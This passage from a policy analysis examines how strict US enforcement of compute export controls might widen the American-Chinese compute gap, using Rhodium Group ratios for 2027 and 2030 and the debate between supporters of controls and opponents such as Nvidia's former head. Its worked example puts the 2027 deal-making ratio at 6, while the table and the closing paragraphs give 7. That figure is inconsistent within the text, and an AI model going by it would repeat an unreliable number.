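A bigger limitation for controlling Chinese training is that the US government can't put evaluators in Chinese laboratories as it can in American ones. Rhodium Group points out that if advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing its development at home, the United States can accept that slowdown only if China slows down too. A narrow control on American developers could therefore increase the demand for broad controls on Chinese ones. An agreement between the two countries might reduce that demand, but each would need a way to check the other's training runs.

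### How far strict enforcement would widen the gap

Rhodium Group has estimated how much broader controls could slow China. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two policies. In the first, a deal-making White House lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud companies. In the second, the US government strictly enforces limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws licences for the H200. The table shows how many times as much compute the United States would have under each policy.

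| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement raises the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 from 6 to 12. If American compute is 100 units, the amount available to Chinese firms falls from about 16.7 units to 8.3. These are estimates of the controls' intended effect, and they cover compute for every purpose. If Chinese firms used 10% of their compute for frontier training and the controls reduced every use by the same proportion, training would lose about 0.8 units and other uses 7.5.

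Chinese firms could keep all 1.7 units of their frontier training and absorb the cut by reducing everything else from 15 units to about 6.7, a fall of 56%. Ordinary users would then bear the whole loss, so the collateral share would be 100%.

But a developer that wants to match its American rivals needs a similar amount of compute, not a similar share. If American developers also use 10% for frontier training, they use 10 units. Chinese firms could match that with 60% of their 16.7 units, but 8.3 units would not be enough even if they used them all for frontier training. This is the best argument that a broad control can reach frontier training despite its high collateral share.

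The argument is weaker if the aim is to match one company. Suppose four American developers each use 2.5 units. One Chinese developer could match any one of them with 30% of the 8.3 units that remain, which would be expensive but possible for a determined government. The intended effect of strict enforcement therefore depends on how compute is divided among companies as well as between countries, and the national ratio measures neither.

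### Whether the gap justifies the cost

Supporters of strict enforcement, including Anthropic, think that AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help. They argue that the first country to reach that point could gain a decisive lead, and that the United States has limited time to use its compute advantage to secure that lead. On this view, a collateral share of 90% is acceptable because the alternative is to leave the most dangerous use unrestricted, and temporary lost sales and higher chip prices are better than risking a permanent loss of the lead.

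Opponents see AI that helps build AI as another step in normal development. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, is among those who argue that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and that selling to Chinese companies would keep them dependent on American technology. The Chinese government has been discouraging the use of American chips, which weakens the second argument and means that looser licensing may bring in less revenue than its supporters hope.

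In Rhodium's figures, the size of the US lead depends on whether the first argument is right. Strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth gives a gap of 5 in 2030, the same as deal-making with slow growth. If the controls caused China's faster growth in chip production, the United States would have borne their economic costs and ended up with the same lead as under the looser policy. If Chinese production grew at the same pace under both policies, strict enforcement would leave a wider gap, whether that pace was fast or slow.

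The difference is clearer before 2030, with a gap of 12 instead of 7 in 2027. People who expect the decisive advances within a year or two should therefore care most about 2027, while those who expect slow progress should care more about what Chinese fabs can make in 2030. The two groups disagree mainly about how soon AI will be able to improve itself and how much an early lead would be worth, so better forecasts of suppliers' losses or memory prices would not settle their disagreement.

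Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two sides' preferred policies, partly because the White House fears Chinese retaliation, so neither policy may be properly tested. That fear is a reason to include retaliation in any estimate of collateral damage, since China's rare earth licensing halted production at car factories that had nothing to do with frontier training.
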